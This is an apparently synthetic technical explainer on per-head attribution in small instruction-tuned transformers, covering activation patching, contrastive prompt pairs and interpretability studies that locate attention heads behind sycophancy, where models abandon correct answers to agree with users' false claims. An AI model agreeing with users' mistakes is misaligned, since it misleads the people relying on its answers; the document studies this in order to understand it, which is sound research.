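# Per-Head Attribution in Small Instruction-Tuned Transformers

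## Attention heads and small instruction-tuned models

Per-head attribution is a group of methods for scoring how much each attention head in a language model contributes to a given behaviour. Attention heads are the units that carry information from one place in a text to another. Even a small model has hundreds of them, so in practice researchers use the scores to rank the heads and decide which to examine first.

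Gemma-2-2B-IT, a 2-billion-parameter chat model from Google, sometimes says yes when a user writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney and asks whether that is correct. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's mistake. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, tested the model on trivia questions of this form and identified 13 of its 208 attention heads that ranked near the top both for sycophancy and for judging false statements. Switching off those 13 heads raised the model's rate of agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging plain statements true or false barely changed (69% before, 70% after). Pandey interprets these heads as carrying a signal that the claim is wrong, which would mean they had been holding agreement back.

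### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's technical report on the model family, lists 26 layers and vectors of 2,304 numbers for the 2B model. Each layer has an attention part followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately.

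Each part computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result back to that vector. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix, W_U, to get one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

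Only attention moves information between positions, and a head does so in two separable operations. The first settles where the head reads from. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position up to and including it, and the match between query and keys gives a set of weights A that sum to one. The second operation settles what the head copies. Each position j also has a value vector v(j), a linear function of the residual stream there, and the head averages the values using the weights:

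z = Σ A(j) v(j)

In Gemma-2-2B, z has 256 numbers. The head's slice of the output matrix, W_O(head), stretches it back to 2,304, and the result is the head write, the vector the head adds to the residual stream at that position:

head write = W_O(head) × z(head)

Two heads can therefore attend to the same word but extract different information from it, or extract the same kind of information from different words.

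Most descriptions of transformers present the last step differently. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, for instance, write it in the standard way: the layer lays the z vectors of all its heads end to end and multiplies the long vector by one large matrix W_O. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting W_O into one slice per head gives an identical result:

attention output = W_O(1) z(1) + W_O(2) z(2) + … + W_O(H) z(H)

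Per-head attribution depends on the attention layer's output being a sum with one term per head. A researcher can measure, delete or replace one head's term without changing the other terms in that layer. The sum covers only attention, so a ranking of heads leaves out the MLP blocks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) counts each head and each MLP block as one component, which gives 234 components for Gemma 2 2B, 26 of them MLP blocks.

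### Direct and indirect effects

A head write can reach the logits by two routes. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, separates them in two lines of algebra. Let a be the head write and R(a) everything that the later parts of the model compute once a is in the stream. Then

logits = W_U (a + R(a)) = W_U a + W_U R(a)

The first term is the direct effect, in which the head's output stays unchanged in the residual stream and W_U converts it into logits. The second is the indirect effect, which passes through later heads and MLPs. Suppose an early head moves a "this claim is false" signal to the last position, and a head ten layers later uses it to raise the logit for "No". The early head's direct effect may be close to zero even though the answer depends on that head.

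The algebra simplifies the model. R takes in the whole residual stream, including what every other component wrote, so one head's indirect effect is meaningful only as a comparison between two runs, one with the head's usual output and one with that output removed or replaced. Wendler also leaves out the normalisation that rescales the stream before W_U, noting that a first-order approximation handles it well. Gemma 2 caps its final logits with the nonlinear function 30 × tanh(logit/30). Raw logits of 25 and 20 become about 20.5 and 17.5, so a gap of 5 shrinks to about 3. The cap preserves the order of the tokens, but the heads' direct effects no longer add up exactly to the model's output logits.

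### Turning a behaviour into a number

The usual measure of behaviour is the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer token, such as "Yes", minus the logit of another, such as "No". It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities, and adding the same amount to every logit does not change it.

To connect the logit difference to a particular head, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in the property under study (choosing such prompts is a craft of its own). Activation patching copies a head's output from one run, the source, into the other, the target, and measures how the logit difference changes. Normalised recovery puts that change on a common scale:

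recovery = (patched − target) / (source − target)

All three quantities are logit differences. If the source run gives +4, the target run −2 and the patched run +1, patching the head has moved the logit difference 3 of the 6 points from target to source, a recovery of 0.5. The formula works in either direction. Li and Subramani describe patching from a corrupted prompt into a clean one, while Pandey patches clean outputs into the corrupted run.

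Recovery can fall below 0, when the patch pushes the answer the wrong way, or rise above 1. It also becomes unstable when source and target hardly differ, because the denominator is then close to zero. Pandey found a similar problem with Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model that normally agrees with false claims only 1% of the time. With every head switched off and a single one restored, the model agreed 41% of the time. That is 41 times the normal rate, but Pandey recommends reporting the shift of 40 percentage points as the main result instead of the ratio.

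### The chat template and the last prompt token

Developers make an instruction-tuned model by taking one that predicts ordinary text and training it further to answer requests. Google fine-tuned Gemma 2 on pairs of prompts and responses, applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, and then averaged several of the resulting models. Every conversation in this training follows a fixed layout, called the chat template, in which special tokens mark the start and end of each turn and a label identifies the speaker. The prompt ends just after the label that opens the model's turn.

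Most studies take their measurements at the last prompt token. The model computes the first token of its reply from the residual stream there, and it is the only prompt position that can draw on the entire prompt. The token is also the same whatever the user wrote, so measurements from different prompts are comparable and can be averaged. However, it is part of the formatting, so some of what a head writes there may concern the format more than the content.

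Small errors in the template can spoil a measurement. Some chat tokenizers merge neighbouring whitespace into one token, which shifts the position under study without warning. Pandey had to locate the position in the token sequence itself to avoid this. Models also differ in how much the wording around a question affects them. Google scored its models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, under 12 combinations of formatting and evaluation method. The standard deviation of the scores was 2.1 points for Gemma 2 2B and 0.9 for the 9B version, compared with 6.9 for Mistral 7B.

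### Behaviours that are free text

A logit difference compares two tokens, but most behaviours of interest in a chat model appear in whole sentences. A sycophantic reply, for example, might begin with "Yes", "You're", "Great" or "Actually". Researchers can use a first-token proxy, phrasing the question so that the first word of the reply reveals the behaviour. They can also write the start of the reply for the model. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, a study of how models look up entries in a list, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) open the model's turn with "The value of mango is", so that the next token has to be the answer. Nam and colleagues instead score the log-probability of a whole text, which requires a target text.

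Many recent small models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This complicates attribution, because with this thinking mode on, the first output token contains no information about the verdict. Researchers can turn the mode off, but they would then be studying the model in a state in which people may not use it.

The remaining option is to let the model write freely and have a classifier or another language model judge the text. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) switched off the heads of eleven models one at a time, asked each damaged model to tell the story of Cinderella, and ran the answers through a classifier trained mainly on transcripts of speakers with and without aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain injury. This method measures the behaviour itself, but it can be coarse. In Llama-2-13B-chat,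 1,305 of 1,600 single-head removals left the story unchanged word for word. The models always produced their most probable next token, so a shift in the logits affected the story only if it was large enough to change which token ranked first. Qwen3.5-2B was far more sensitive, and only 1 of its 336 heads could be removed without changing the story.

Judges also make mistakes. Human experts accepted the classifier's label for 90% of the answers from models with heads removed. On a second set of answers, which the researchers had distorted by adding a vector to the residual stream, the classifier matched at least one of two experts 65% of the time, and a language-model judge did so 55% of the time. The experts agreed with each other on 80% of these answers.

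### Shared keys and values

In the original transformer, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Nearly all current small models instead use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Google adopted it for Gemma 2 because it needs fewer parameters and runs faster. The average benchmark score of a 9B model was almost the same with grouped-query attention (50.8) as with separate keys and values (50.3).

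| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Heads per set of keys and values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 8 | 208 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 12 | 336 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 576 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 4 |

The totals count heads by their queries. Each head keeps its own query, attention weights and slice of W_O, so its head write is just as well defined when heads share keys and values. But sharing leaves fewer interventions that affect one head alone. Changing a value vector in Qwen2.5-3B changes it for eight heads at once, which is a good reason to intervene on z, after each head has formed its own average. The two smallest Gemma 4 models also share stored keys and values across layers, in 20 of 35 and 18 of 42 layers respectively, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

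### The extra normalisation in Gemma

Most transformers normalise the input to each attention layer and add the output to the residual stream as it is. Gemma 2 normalises the output as well, and Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 keep this step. If y is the sum of the head writes in a layer, what reaches the stream is

g × y / rms(y)

where rms(y) is the root mean square of y's entries, a measure of its size, and g is a learned scale for each dimension. The vector W_O(head) z(head) is therefore no longer what the head adds. Its actual contribution is that vector times g, divided by a number that depends on all the heads in the layer together.

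Suppose a layer has two heads whose writes are at right angles and have lengths 3 and 4. Their sum has length 5, so if we ignore g and scale the total to length 1, the heads contribute 0.6 and 0.8. If we remove the larger head, the normalisation scales the remaining write to length 1, so the smaller head's contribution grows from 0.6 to 1 even though that head is unchanged. Removing a head from a Gemma model therefore also scales up the contributions of the other heads in its layer, and some of the measured effect comes from that change.

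One remedy is to record rms(y) in the intact run and hold it fixed, which makes the sum exact again. Pandey's scoring formula stops at W_O, before this step. All heads in a layer share the same divisor, so it affects comparisons within a layer less than comparisons between layers. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, Pandey found that scores in the first layer were about 100 times as large as elsewhere, enough to dominate the ranking, and attributed this to the architecture.

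### Small models without ordinary heads in every layer

Some of the newest small models have replaced most of their attention layers. According to Qwen, Alibaba's model team, Qwen3.5-4B consists of eight repeats of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. Gated DeltaNet is a form of linear attention that compresses everything read so far into a fixed-size state, which it updates token by token. It keeps no separate record of earlier tokens to attend to. IBM's Granite-4.0-H goes further, with ordinary attention in only four of its 40 layers. The small hybrids in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, of 30 November 2026, have from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, but they are base models without instruction tuning. Gemma 4 still uses ordinary attention in every layer, although in most layers a head can attend only to a limited window of recent tokens.

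In a hybrid model, even the number of heads depends on how a head is defined. *Look at Where You Think* (2026), a study of how Qwen3.5-4B inspects images, covers 128 heads, 16 in each of the eight attention layers. The aphasia researchers count 896 in the same model, because each linear-attention layer also has 32 heads with their own slices of an output matrix. The outputs of these heads add up in the usual way, so a head can be removed, but it has no attention weights to show where it read from.

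Results from Zeng and colleagues suggest that restricting a study to the 128 ordinary heads, though convenient, can miss the decisive step. In Qwen3.5-9B, they traced list lookup to an attention layer that fetches the requested entry. They then replaced the output of the three linear layers just before it, at the final position, with the output from a prompt that asked about a different entry. The model gave the other prompt's answer in 99% of cases, so the linear layers had determined which entry the attention layer fetched.

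### Why researchers work at this size

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every head and prompt pair. Pandey tested Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, on 30 pairs, or 6,240 patched runs per behaviour. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 heads and 150 pairs, the total is 153,600. Each run is short because it only produces the logits for one token, and a single graphics card with 96 GB of memory was enough for all of Pandey's models below ten billion parameters.

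Per-head patching takes much more compute on larger models. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, has 5,120 heads. Pandey skipped per-head patching at 32 billion parameters and above, putting the compute required at more than 50 GPU-hours per model in one passage and more than 100 in another, and instead patched the chosen heads as a single group. Between one and nine billion parameters, a researcher with one good GPU can test every head individually. Models of this size can follow instructions, refuse requests and give in to users much as larger ones do. Testing combinations of heads takes far more runs, since even Gemma-2-2B has 21,528 pairs of heads and Llama-3.1-8B has 523,776.

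## Contrastive prompt pairs and what they measure

A contrastive pair is two prompts that differ only in the property under study and on which the model behaves differently. Researchers score each head by what changes between the two. They use pairs because a head writes to the residual stream at every token, whatever the model is about to do. When a user claims that Sydney is the capital of Australia, for example, what a head writes at the last token may depend on the prompt's language, chat template and topic as well as on the mistake, so the size of that vector alone is weak evidence about sycophancy.

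As a rough model, a head's writes on the two prompts are

write 1 = c + p₁ + e₁

write 2 = c + p₂ + e₂

where c comes from what the prompts have in common, p from the property under study, and e from anything else that happens to differ, such as a rare word or an extra sentence. Subtraction removes c and leaves (p₁ − p₂) + (e₁ − e₂). Nothing in the result separates the two brackets, so the score credits both to the behaviour. Averaging over many pairs shrinks the differences that vary at random from pair to pair, but it has no effect on a difference that always runs the same way, as when the sycophantic prompt is always the longer one.

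The behaviour direction is the mean residual-stream vector on one side of the contrast minus the mean on the other, so whatever the two means share cancels out. Similarly, activation patching copies a head's output from one run into another, which changes only the part of the output that differs between the runs.

The logit difference adds a second contrast, between possible answers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the example of a head that raises the logits of all names. That head's effect cancels in the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". A researcher who looked only at the logit of "Mary" would count the head as part of the mechanism for choosing the right name.

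### When the answer letter takes the credit

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) designed a contrast that let them check what the score measured. They turned NormBank, a dataset of actions that are taboo, normal or expected depending on the setting, into multiple-choice prompts in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They used these prompts to compute behaviour directions in four instruction-tuned models of seven to nine billion parameters, then steered the models by adding a direction to the residual stream during a run. The directions seemed to work, shifting the models towards the intended judgement by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale after the effect of random vectors was subtracted.

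The researchers then reassigned the letters without changing the directions. With A for expected, B for taboo and C for normal, steering moved the models 3.00 towards the target's original letter and 0.33 away from the target's meaning. The effect persisted when the identifiers changed from A, B, C to X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3, and it followed the identifier when the options were reordered. A component with about 15% of each direction's squared length accounted for 96% of the effect.

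Directions computed at individual attention heads also followed the answer's letter more than its meaning, in all three models that Gao and colleagues tested this way. However, directions from Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgements, mostly followed the meaning. A researcher who always puts the same answer under the same letter cannot tell whether a direction follows the letter or the meaning. Varying the letters from pair to pair, so that each meaning appears under each letter equally often, would cancel the letter's effect.

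### Building a pair

The usual advice, which goes back to Zhang and Nanda, is to make the smallest edit that changes the behaviour, and to swap tokens instead of adding noise. Before their paper, some researchers corrupted a prompt by adding large random numbers to the embeddings of its key tokens (the vectors that represent the tokens at the model's input). Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on GPT-2 small, a base model from 2019, with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the correct continuation is "Mary". GPT-2 small has three "name mover" heads for this task, which copy whichever name they attend to.

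On intact sentences, the name movers put on average 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the pattern stayed the same with the two names' roles exchanged. When they added noise to that token instead, the heads split their attention between the names, 0.26 and 0.21. They call this tentative evidence that the noise disturbed how these heads operate as well as removing information, but they recommend swapping tokens wherever a comparable one exists.

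The choice of token also affected which heads the techniques identified. Swapping the second "John" identified one of the three name movers by logit difference. Changing the first "John" and the "Mary" instead identified all three with almost every technique. Each edit traces different information through the model, so a head missing from one ranking may still matter for the task.

*AutoLexSteer* (2026) generates contrasts automatically, using lists of associated words instead of sentences. The two lists in a pair share two or three clues, and each has four or five of its own. GPT-4o wrote 500 pairs of lists for each contrast between two words. Filters, including some for clues that give the answer away, reduced these to about 165. Discarding two thirds of the pairs is reasonable when every remaining pair has the same format on both sides.

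A swap should also preserve the number of tokens, so that each position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other and a researcher can patch a head at any position. This is not always possible. For example, adding a user's opinion to a prompt makes it longer and shifts every later token. Researchers can still compare the last token if both prompts end in the same words.

Most studies then screen the prompt pairs, keeping only those on which the behaviour flips. If the model behaves the same way on both prompts, the pair provides no information about the behaviour, and normalised recovery becomes unstable. The resulting scores describe only the retained pairs, which may be a minority.

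Researchers should also choose heads on one set of items and test them on another. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) shows how strong a score can look without this step. The study compared correct and wrong responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B. For each head, it drew a line through the two group means and measured how far apart the groups lay along it. For the top heads the gap exceeded 1.3 standard deviations, normally a large effect. But the two mean vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosines between 0.96 and 0.998 (1 means the same direction). The study concludes that the groups are not linearly separable.

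The cosines don't justify that conclusion. If both groups share a large common vector, their means will have a cosine near 1 even when a small difference separates the groups perfectly. A better reason for doubt is that the study measured separation on the same samples it used to fit each line. In a space with many dimensions, a line fitted this way will separate even two random groups to some extent, so new items are needed to tell whether the difference is real.

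Near-duplicates must stay on the same side of the split. Gao and colleagues put all items with the same setting and action in the same split. Pandey took a related precaution when comparing two behaviours, drawing the sycophancy prompts and the true-or-false prompts from separate halves of 400 trivia items. This prevented a head that responds to a particular name from linking the two behaviours by accident.

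The last step is to repeat the measurement with several phrasings of the prompt. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) used seven types of prompt to compute directions from the same data. The cosine similarities between these directions ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no prompt type steered consistently better than the others. A direction computed from a single phrasing is therefore one of several that would have steered about as well.

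The set of heads may be more stable than the direction. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares written instructions with lists of worked examples in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It identifies heads whose output, converted into vocabulary words, describes the task, such as "cities" when the prompt asks for a capital. On average, 73% of these heads were the same for both prompt styles. The criterion was lenient, since a head qualified if one of its top ten words matched the task in at least 10% of prompts.

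### One question in several versions

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) follow most of these steps and add a third prompt to the usual pair. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B-it. They reason that adding a user's wrong opinion changes both the content of the prompt and the model's answer. A head that carries the opinion will score highly on such a pair, but so will a head that only helps to produce whichever answer the model gives.

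The table applies their design, and the one that Pandey used, to the question about Australia.

| Version | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | What is the capital of Australia? (A) Perth (B) Sydney (C) Melbourne (D) Canberra | D |
| Deceptive | The plain prompt plus "I believe the answer is (B)." | B, if the model gives in |
| Label-swapped | The plain question with (A) Perth (D) Sydney (C) Melbourne (B) Canberra | B |
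| Description | The plain prompt plus "I believe the answer is the harbour city with the famous opera house." | B, if the model gives in |
| Pushback | The plain prompt, the model's answer (D), then "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | A, B or C, if the model gives in |
| Wrong claim | I believe the answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is Sydney. Am I correct? | Yes, if the model gives in |
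| Right claim | I believe the answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is Canberra. Am I correct? | Yes |

The deceptive prompt adds an opinion to the plain prompt, and the answer changes from D to B. The answer also changes from D to B in the label-swapped prompt, but that prompt contains no opinion and B is correct. A head that matters in both contrasts is probably involved in producing the answer. A head that matters only in contrasts that include the deceptive prompt is probably related to the opinion. The wrong and right claims both contain an opinion, so comparing them isolates the effect of whether the opinion is true.

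Chen and colleagues began with 2,476 questions from 15 MMLU subjects in science, medicine and engineering, leaving out subjects that require calculation in several steps. Every prompt ended with the beginning of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (", so that the next token had to be a letter. A question had to pass four screens:

1. The model answers the plain prompt correctly.
2. When the correct option exchanges letters with a wrong one, the model follows the correct text to its new letter. This must work for each of the three wrong options.
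3. The model also follows the correct text when the two texts change places and the letters stay put, again for all three wrong options.
4. For at least one wrong option, stating it as the user's opinion makes the model prefer it to the correct answer.

The two swap screens remove questions on which the model has memorised a letter or favours a position. If several wrong opinions could mislead the model, the researchers used the most effective one. In Llama, 32.8% of the questions that passed the first three screens also passed the fourth. All the head scores come from questions that the model can answer but gets wrong when the prompt includes a wrong opinion. Selecting questions and opinions this way makes the mechanism easier to find, but the heads may matter less on ordinary questions.

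### Opinion heads and answer-retrieval heads

Chen and colleagues first patched the whole residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, from the plain run into each of the other two. In Llama, patching into the label-swapped run had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large one from layer 17. Patching into the deceptive run began to restore the correct answer around layer 12. Information about the opinion had therefore reached the last token several layers before the model retrieved an answer. The logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer, also showed no answer standing out before layer 17. They call this boundary the critical layer and found it at layer 17 in Mistral and layer 27 in Gemma.

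Chen and colleagues then patched single heads. After Llama's critical layer, a head's effect in one contrast strongly predicted its effect in the other (r=0.85), as one would expect of heads that produce the answer regardless of the reason for it. They call these answer-retrieval heads. Before the critical layer, the correlation was only 0.26, and a small group of heads, which they call opinion heads, had a clear effect only in the deceptive contrast.

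The low correlation is limited evidence. The researchers defined the critical layer as the last one at which patching into the label-swapped run has little effect, so the early heads could hardly show large effects in that contrast, and correlations tend to be weak when one set of values is near zero. Some early heads still have a substantial effect in the deceptive contrast, which is better evidence.

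Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read an answer from each head's output, support the distinction. In the deceptive run, the opinion heads strongly encoded the wrong answer that the user had named, but not the correct one. The answer-retrieval heads encoded the answer the model was about to give, which was correct in the plain run and wrong in the deceptive run.

In another test, Chen and colleagues copied a head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one. Copying from an answer-retrieval head made the first question's wrong answer considerably more likely, while copying from an opinion head had about one-fifth of that effect. They infer that opinion heads carry a reference, something like "the option the user named", which later heads resolve using the prompt. General weakness in opinion heads is unlikely to explain the difference, because in a separate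 comparison on the multiple-choice questions, the ten strongest heads of each kind had nearly the same average recovery, 0.116 for opinion heads and 0.118 for answer-retrieval heads.

The researchers used two interventions to test how far the behaviour depends on the opinion heads. They patched in the heads' outputs from the plain run, adding one head at a time. They also ablated heads by setting their outputs to zero, which removes anything else those heads do as well. Before either intervention, the model gave the user's wrong answer on 100% of the questions, because the screens had selected for this.

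| Model | Wrong answers left after patching | Most accuracy regained under pressure by ablating one head | Most accuracy lost on plain prompts by ablating one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.0% (10 heads), 13.1% (20 heads) | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

Ablating several opinion heads together removed most of Llama's sycophantic answers but barely changed its accuracy on plain prompts. In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion signal is spread over more heads. Chen and colleagues chose the order of ablation from each head's individual results, ranking heads by accuracy on deceptive and plain prompts combined. They describe no separate set of questions for the final test, so the combined effect may be somewhat smaller on new questions.

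Most of the opinion heads were already present before instruction tuning. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Llama-3.1-8B base model. It has no chat template, so they replaced the user's opinion with a bare statement, "The answer is (B)." Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same in both versions. The late heads had nearly identical effects in the two versions. The ten early heads that were strongest in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.051 in the base model, less than half their effect in the tuned model.

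### Changing the wording

All these results could depend on the sentence "I believe the answer is (B)." To test this, Chen and colleagues repeated the head-by-head patching with other forms of pressure and compared the ten strongest early heads each time.

They first moved to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers, so there were no answer letters. The wrong opinion was the model's next-best guess, which another language model checked was plausible and really different from the right answer. In Llama, eight of the top ten heads were the same as in the original setting, and the effects of all early heads correlated at r=0.85 between the two settings. Eight of the top ten also stayed the same (r=0.73) when the user stated the opinion in a second turn, after the model had answered correctly.

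A head could still score highly by copying words that the opinion and the answer share. The researchers therefore had a language model describe each wrong option without using any of its content words. Hydrogen, for example, became "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". Eight of the top ten heads remained in the top ten (r=0.86). None of the opinion heads met both criteria for an induction head, a common type of head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. The same early heads also appeared under all three changes of wording in Mistral and Gemma.

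When the user asked only "Are you sure?", the overlap fell to four of ten heads and the correlation to 0.27. The extra turn cannot explain this, since the prompts with a second-turn opinion also had one and their overlap was eight of ten. Some heads that opposed the change of answer when the user named an alternative now promoted it. Probes could read the original correct answer from several of these heads, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the heads suppress it. However, the probes show only that the information is present, not how the heads use it. Mistral gave a similar result. Gemma changed its answer after this kind of pushback on only 12 questions, too few to analyse its heads.

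The "Are you sure?" result also helps address a weakness of the original pair. The deceptive prompt has an extra sentence in which the user speaks in the first person, and the label-swapped prompt does not control for that. If the opinion heads responded to any remark from the user, they should have dominated under pushback too. Adding a filler sentence to the plain prompt, such as "I have not looked up the answer", would control for this more directly.

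### Which contrast defines sycophancy

Chen and colleagues object to the pair of prompts Pandey used to identify sycophancy heads. Both prompts contain the user's opinion in identical wording, so the contribution of a head that merely carries the opinion is about equal on both sides and largely cancels. The consistent difference between the prompts is whether the opinion is true, so Chen and colleagues argue that the heads found this way probably track truthfulness rather than the opinion itself. In their own plain and deceptive prompts, the opinion appears on only one side, so it does not cancel.

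Contrastive prompt pairs are useful because subtracting one prompt's head writes from the other's removes what the two have in common. A model that agrees with everything, for example, gives the same answer to the right claim and the wrong claim, so agreement itself cannot explain any difference between its head writes. Qwen3-8B came close to this in one of Pandey's tests, where it agreed with wrong opinions 100% of the time.

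The ablation results also fit the objection. When Pandey switched off the 13 heads in Gemma-2-2B-IT, agreement with false claims rose sharply, whereas switching off opinion heads makes a model less sycophantic. A model could easily contain both kinds, with some heads that detect false claims and others that carry information about the user's belief. The overlap between the 13 heads and those for judging false statements is also less surprising if both contrasts vary the truth of a claim.

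Much of the disagreement is about what to call the heads. Pandey asked whether a model registers a mistake while agreeing with it, and contrasting true and false claims suits that question. The same contrast is a poor measure of how an opinion changes the answer, and "sycophancy heads" is a misleading name for the heads it identifies. Both studies include Gemma-2-9B-IT, so their lists of heads could be compared directly, but neither paper does this.

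Prompts in which the user states a correct opinion are another useful comparison. If the user says "I believe the answer is (D)" and D is right, the prompt contains an opinion but the answer stays the same as in the plain run. A change of answer would then explain little of the difference in head writes. However, the logit difference may barely change, which makes patching scores unstable.

### Responses sorted by a judge

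Editing a prompt does not always produce the behaviour on demand, so some studies put all prompts in the same form and have a judge sort the model's responses. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They asked questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, challenged each answer with polite doubt, and used a language model to judge whether the answers were correct. Gemma abandoned a correct answer in 21% of all cases and kept it in 31%. They then trained a probe on each head to distinguish these two groups.

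The user's challenge is the same in both groups, so a head cannot score highly just by detecting differences in the pushback. The questions, however, differ between the groups. A model may give way mostly on questions where its confidence was low, and a head that tracks confidence would then look like a sycophancy head. The replies differ too. One of the paper's examples of giving in opens with "You are absolutely correct to question me!", while the firm reply begins "I understand your doubt, but actually". A probe that reads activations from the reply can therefore succeed on wording alone, which may partly explain why the best residual-stream probe in Gemma reached 99.6% accuracy.

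Genadi and colleagues also steered the selected heads, which reduced the share of correct answers that Llama abandoned from 51.7% to 25.0%, and Gemma's from 40.7% to 34.4%. This shows that the heads influence the behaviour, but it does not establish that the probes detected sycophancy in them.

Measuring at the last prompt token, before the reply exists, avoids the problem with wording. *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) sorted a model's short answers to maths problems into correct and incorrect groups and compared each head's output at that position. The two groups still contained different problems, and the easier ones were presumably more often in the correct group. The replies also tended to start differently, with "To" for correct answers and a dollar sign for incorrect ones.

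This difference in the first token matters because the method ranks heads by how much they favour the tokens that precede correct answers. When Dutta and colleagues steered the chosen heads, the models began to write out short derivations, often starting with "To", and accuracy on the GSM8K maths test rose by an average of 16 percentage points. The paper presents this as a way of eliciting reasoning. Although the contrast was labelled "correctness", it may have found something closer to a habit of working through the problem before answering.

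Choosing between multiple-choice and free-text designs involves the same trade-off between control and realism. *AmbiSteer* (2026), a study of how vision-language models handle ambiguous questions, tested directions from both kinds of contrast. Multiple-choice answers are easier to match, but the researchers wanted to change open-ended answers. It was unclear whether a cleaner contrast or greater similarity to the final use would matter more.

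### Opposed system prompts

To study a trait such as sarcasm or warmth, researchers often write two opposed system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote five pairs for each trait, with one prompt asking for the trait and the other for its opposite. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct then produced 400 responses. The researchers kept responses to the positive prompts only if they were rated above 50 for the trait, and responses to the negative prompts only if they were rated below 50. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used a similar procedure for 240 traits, with ratings from 0 to 100, and required a gap of at least 50 points between the two sides.

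This approach combines an edited prompt with a judge. The questions can be the same on both sides, and the judge's ratings confirm that the instruction worked, but the instruction always differs. A head that attends to the words "be sarcastic" will score highly even if it plays no part when the model is sarcastic without being asked. Both studies also averaged activations over the response, so the contrast includes text that the model had already written.

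Opposed instructions may not have opposite effects. In *PromptCD*, Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-2-7B-chat passages that contradicted well-known facts and told it either to follow the passage or to rely on its own knowledge. The first instruction made the passage's answer much more probable and the second made the remembered answer more probable, but neither had much effect on the other answer. A third run with neither instruction would show how much each instruction contributes to a head's score.

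The two prompts can also differ in ways unrelated to the trait. For instructed lying, Pandey told the model "You are a dishonest assistant" and asked it to assert a particular wrong answer. The honest prompt asked it to answer the question truthfully and supplied no answer, so a head that merely copies an answer from the prompt could score as a lying head.

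## Scoring a head by what it writes

The way to score heads that takes the least compute is to run the model on both sides of each contrastive pair and record what every head writes at the last prompt token. This takes two runs per pair, however many heads the model has.

Let Δw be a head's mean write (its output to the residual stream) on one side of the contrast minus its mean write on the other. Three scores each reduce Δw to a single number: direct logit attribution, projection onto a behaviour direction, and write norm. A fourth score is the accuracy of a linear probe trained on the head's individual outputs. The four scores often rank heads' importance differently because they measure different properties of a head's output.

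### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution measures a head's direct effect on the logit difference. Let u(Yes) be the output vector for "Yes", the part of the unembedding matrix that produces its logit. The final normalisation divides the stream by its root mean square, s, and multiplies each dimension by a learned scale, γ. If we record s in the actual run and treat it as a constant, everything between the stream and the logit difference is linear, so each head has its own term:

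direct logit attribution = (u(Yes) − u(No)) · (γ × write) / s

With s fixed, the terms for all heads, all MLP blocks and the token embedding add up exactly to the logit difference (before the cap that Gemma 2 applies to its logits). The score does not include the change in s that removing a head would cause, which would rescale every other contribution. All heads at a given position share the same s, so it does not affect their order within a prompt. However, γ can change the order because it gives some dimensions more weight than others, so it is safer to multiply γ into the output vectors before ranking.

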